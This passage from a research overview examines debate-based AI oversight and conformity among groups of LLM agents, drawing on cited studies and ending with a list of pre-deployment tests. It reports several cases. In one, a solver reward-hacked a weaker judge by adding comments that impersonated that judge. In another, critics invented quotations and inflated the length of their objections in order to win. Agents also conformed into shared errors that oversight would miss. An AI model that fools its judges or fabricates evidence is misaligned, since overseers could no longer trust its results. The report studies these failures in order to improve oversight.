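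| Neutral influencers (Piao and colleagues) | 8.8% less polarization | The influencer has to reach every agent |
| **Memory** | | |
| No reminder of an agent's own opinion (*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*) | Variance grows by about a third less | Opinions become less stable |
| **Roles** | | |
| Contrarian moderators (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues) | Less polarization during an attack | Can increase polarization when there is no attack |
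| AI mediators (Hale and Gratch) | Sellers' negative emotion falls from 0.24 to 0.18 | No clear reduction in failed disputes |
| Setting how agreeable debaters are (Yao and colleagues) | Gains of about 1 point or less on CommonsenseQA | Two peacemakers can do worse than agents with no set role |

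## What the results imply for oversight by debate and for teams of agents

Agents that agree too soon are a particular problem for oversight by debate. In this method, two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, can decide which is right. Developers hope to use it to supervise models whose work people can't check unaided, but it works only if the debaters expose each other's mistakes. Teams of agents also need some disagreement, because one agent can't catch another's error if it makes the same one.

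### Why two opponents might help a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models on a game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then picks the agent that gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each gains by pointing out the other's errors.

Suppose two agents are asked where to go on vacation, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The Alaska agent then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to understand the passport problem, because an agent has already raised it.

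A short debate can also settle a question that would take the judge far too long to check directly. Say an agent claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576. It must also say how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half for the next round. After k rounds, the disputed range contains

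1,048,576 / 2^k

numbers. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

This works because lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least in this example. Irving and colleagues hoped that the same would hold for ordinary questions, but listed several reasons to worry. A judge may cling to a false belief whatever the agents say, or may not understand the point that decides the debate. Training could also go in circles, with honest agents losing the ability to spot lies until lying wins debates again.

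In the original game, agents choose what to argue and may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments instead assign each agent a side.

### How accurate judges are

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024 with different results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had evidence hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. A debater in the first setting can help just by quoting the evidence, while in the second it has to help the judge reason.

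Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another result from 2024, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. This is a good reason to have a second model argue against the first.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models as judges of debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate and chose again.

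| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. People improved the most, but they ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. They had also started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. Consultancy didn't help other participants, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

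Elasky and colleagues may have found why debate helps some model judges and not others. In their experiments on programming problems and visual puzzles, one model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic made judges more accurate in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did less checking once they had a critic's argument to summarize. For one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that included its own check fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

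Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. A judge may therefore not need the long exchanges in which hostility can build up.

Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge cast eight votes, and the solver's reward was the share it won. In the debate version, a critic received the rest. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%.

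### A firm debater may be wrong

When experimenters assign the sides, a debater's firmness is poor evidence that it is right, because the experimenters intended it to be firm. Carro and colleagues required debaters to keep to one line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. Rewards can make a debater firm even when its instructions don't. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the critics received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training they rarely conceded.

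A debater's confidence is not much better as evidence. Debaters with assigned sides both expected to win in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found a similar problem in models that were free to change sides. They scored each model's stated confidence with

score = (p − z)²

where p is 0.75 for high confidence, 0.5 for medium and 0.25 for low, and z is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that always says "high" scores 0.06 when it is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. One of the models, GLM-4.6, scored 0.07–0.08 when right and 0.54–0.55 when wrong, so it must have expressed nearly the same confidence either way.

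Neither experiment varied a debater's confidence to see whether it swayed the judge, so the idea that a confident debater would mislead a judge is only a plausible inference. The judge's own confidence seems to be a more useful sign of whether the verdict is right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident.

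### When the debaters agree

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of letting debating models agree. They collected 620 difficult questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In one version, the models had to defend their first answers. In another, they looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers. Weak models then judged the result.

| What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
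|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Discussion in which models could change sides | 62.1% |

Debate with fixed sides did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Letting the models agree helped, which counts against the idea that a judge always needs the debaters to oppose each other.

But the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had almost no influence on the result once the models agreed. It accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, and more than a third of those were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps". The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, slightly more often than the judge after the discussion.

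Jiang and colleagues also assumed both models were honestly looking for the truth. Oversight matters most when that assumption fails, and a judge that accepts whatever the models agree on can't protect against two models that make the same mistake or share an aim. Stronger judges did about 3 points better when the models argued fixed sides than when they discussed freely, probably because these judges could follow the arguments.

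Peer debates suggest that debaters would often agree quickly, since almost all disagreement in Shu's panel disappeared after one round. A developer could save the debaters' first answers before letting them agree, and send a person a sample of the questions on which those answers differed.

### When style persuades

Researchers have tested other forms of manipulative style on judges, but not hostility. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side was long-winded, used needless jargon, relied on fallacies or kept returning to an early claim. These styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

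The average manipulative argument probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one language model. None of the four styles had a significant effect by itself. Judges were right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%), but each story used only one speaking order, so some of this difference may come from the stories.

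Models can start using harsh language without being told to. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and write in capitals. In a version where the solver could reply, it also used capitals and accused the critic. This looks like escalation, and it came from training two models to win over the same judge. But the researchers noticed it by reading transcripts and didn't measure how much the language influenced the judge. The judge was more accurate in the version with these replies than in the one without them, so a reply can help even when its tone is harsh.

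Verbosity was a clearer problem. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Capping objections at 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

Toxic agents won most of their debates in Mangold's experiments, but no judge compared the arguments, so the results don't show that a hostile debater would win over a judge. Hostility could even lose votes. People in the detective study who correctly identified the manipulative side were less likely to vote for it than the others (48% compared with 63%), and an insult is easier to notice than a fallacy. Researchers could test this by giving judges calm and hostile versions of the same argument, equal in length, sometimes for the right side and sometimes for the wrong one.

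### Judges who talk to each other

Using more judges might reduce each of these problems if the judges don't all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among people who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges that drew on different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

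A panel of judges is itself a team of agents, so a developer who adds judges to check the debaters also has to check the judges for conformity.

### How a group's size changes its choices

Flint and colleagues used a naming game to test how group size affects conformity. Two agents meet at random and each chooses one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a group, but nearly all groups end up using a single word.

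To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities in place of the model. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", a single agent had no clear preference, but groups developed one that was stronger in larger groups.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
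|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can decide the winner, but in a large group luck averages out and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their recent history decides it every time. A developer who tested ten agents would see "White" win more than a quarter of runs and have little warning that it would almost never win among a thousand.

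Interaction can reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". Flint and colleagues don't treat these word choices in a game as evidence of how the models would treat people.

Agreement can become harder as a group grows. Öz describes an experiment in which each agent saw the choices of all the others. Agreement became very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, but groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested. Agreement therefore depends on what agents can see of each other as well as on how many there are.

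### How few agents can change a group

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, live models played the naming game with letters of the alphabet. Groups of 24 agents usually settled on one of ten letters within about 15 rounds. Groups could come to favor a particular letter even when the agents' first choices showed no preference, because agents responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped.

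Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used another one. In groups of 48 running on Llama 3 70B, a committed minority of 2% could be enough to change the whole group's choice. That is

0.02 × 48 ≈ 1 agent

With Llama 2 70B, committed agents sometimes had to make up 67% of a group of 24 (16 agents, a majority) to change the group's choice. The corresponding threshold in an experiment with people was about 25%. It took fewer committed agents when the group had settled on the letter that the model tended to abandon anyway. In groups running on Llama 3.1 70B, agents gave up that letter without any committed agents.

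These thresholds apply to arbitrary choices, where only matching the other agents matters. An agent that can test its code or look up a fact has a reason to resist going along with the others. But many working arrangements are nearly arbitrary, such as who handles a request first or what counts as urgent, and one compromised agent might be able to change them. An agent with orders to radicalize another could do so in conversation, and the committed agents in Ashery and colleagues' study didn't need to argue.

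### Why drifting together can be as harmful as splitting

A split team may duplicate work or fail to reach a decision, but someone can see the disagreement and look into it. It is harder to notice when a team drifts together towards a mistake, because its members agree just as they might if the team were working well.

Suppose three agents check every payment a company makes, and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the share that gets past all three is

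0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If they always make the same mistakes, it is one in ten, a hundred times as many. The company would see three approvals in both cases. Groups in Batra and colleagues' experiments came close to the second case after a long debate, since three agents were then worth little more than one independent voter.

Drift can also lead a group to a position that none of its members would have reached alone, as the reversal among Llama agents shows, so testing each agent separately would miss it. The computational social scientist Giordano De Marzo, whom Öz interviewed, warns that individually well-aligned agents can settle into a misaligned state just by conforming. The experiment behind his warning found that agents conform, but it used meaningless options and so didn't test whether conforming leads to harm.

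Agreement is often a good sign. Chuang and colleagues' agents mostly drifted towards the truth, and a team that never agreed would be useless. But the number of agents that agree is weak evidence that they are right unless they reached their answers separately.

### Checks to run before deployment

A company can test for these problems before it gives a group of agents real work. It should first give single agents the same tasks, with the same model, instructions and number of chances to reconsider. If the group makes more mistakes or takes more harmful actions, interaction is the likely cause. The group may also prove unnecessary. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct, no debate was as accurate as its best member working alone. The best jury of three, which voted without debating, beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

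The company should then vary the size of the group, up to the number it plans to deploy, because a preference may appear or reverse at a size it hasn't tried. Each size needs many runs. An outcome that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Some runs should include one agent that never changes its position, to see how easily it can move the others. Other runs should mix models from different developers, which helped Carro and colleagues' larger panels.

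The company needs to record agents' positions separately from their tone, because Qian's agents became far more critical while mostly keeping their answers. The software can prompt each agent privately for its answer before, during and after the discussion, while a classifier that doesn't see these answers scores the messages for hostility. When the right answer is known, the company should also count how often the only agent with that answer abandons it.

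To measure retaliation, the company can send an agent the same message in a hostile and a calm version and score its replies for hostility. The retaliation rate is then

g = (reply to hostile version − reply to calm version) / (hostile version − calm version)

If the two versions score 5 and 1 and the replies to them average 3 and 1, then g is (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. When two agents like this talk to each other, each reply has half the extra hostility of the one before, and after four replies a sixteenth of it is left. If g is above 1 for both agents, each reply is harsher than the last. A high score for the reply to the calm version would mean the agent is hostile without provocation.

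Real conversations won't follow this formula exactly, since agents remember earlier insults and may react only after several of them. The company should therefore also test the agents in conversations as long as those they would have in actual use. It should run these tests with and without permission to end the conversation, because an agent that can leave may do so before a quarrel gets worse.
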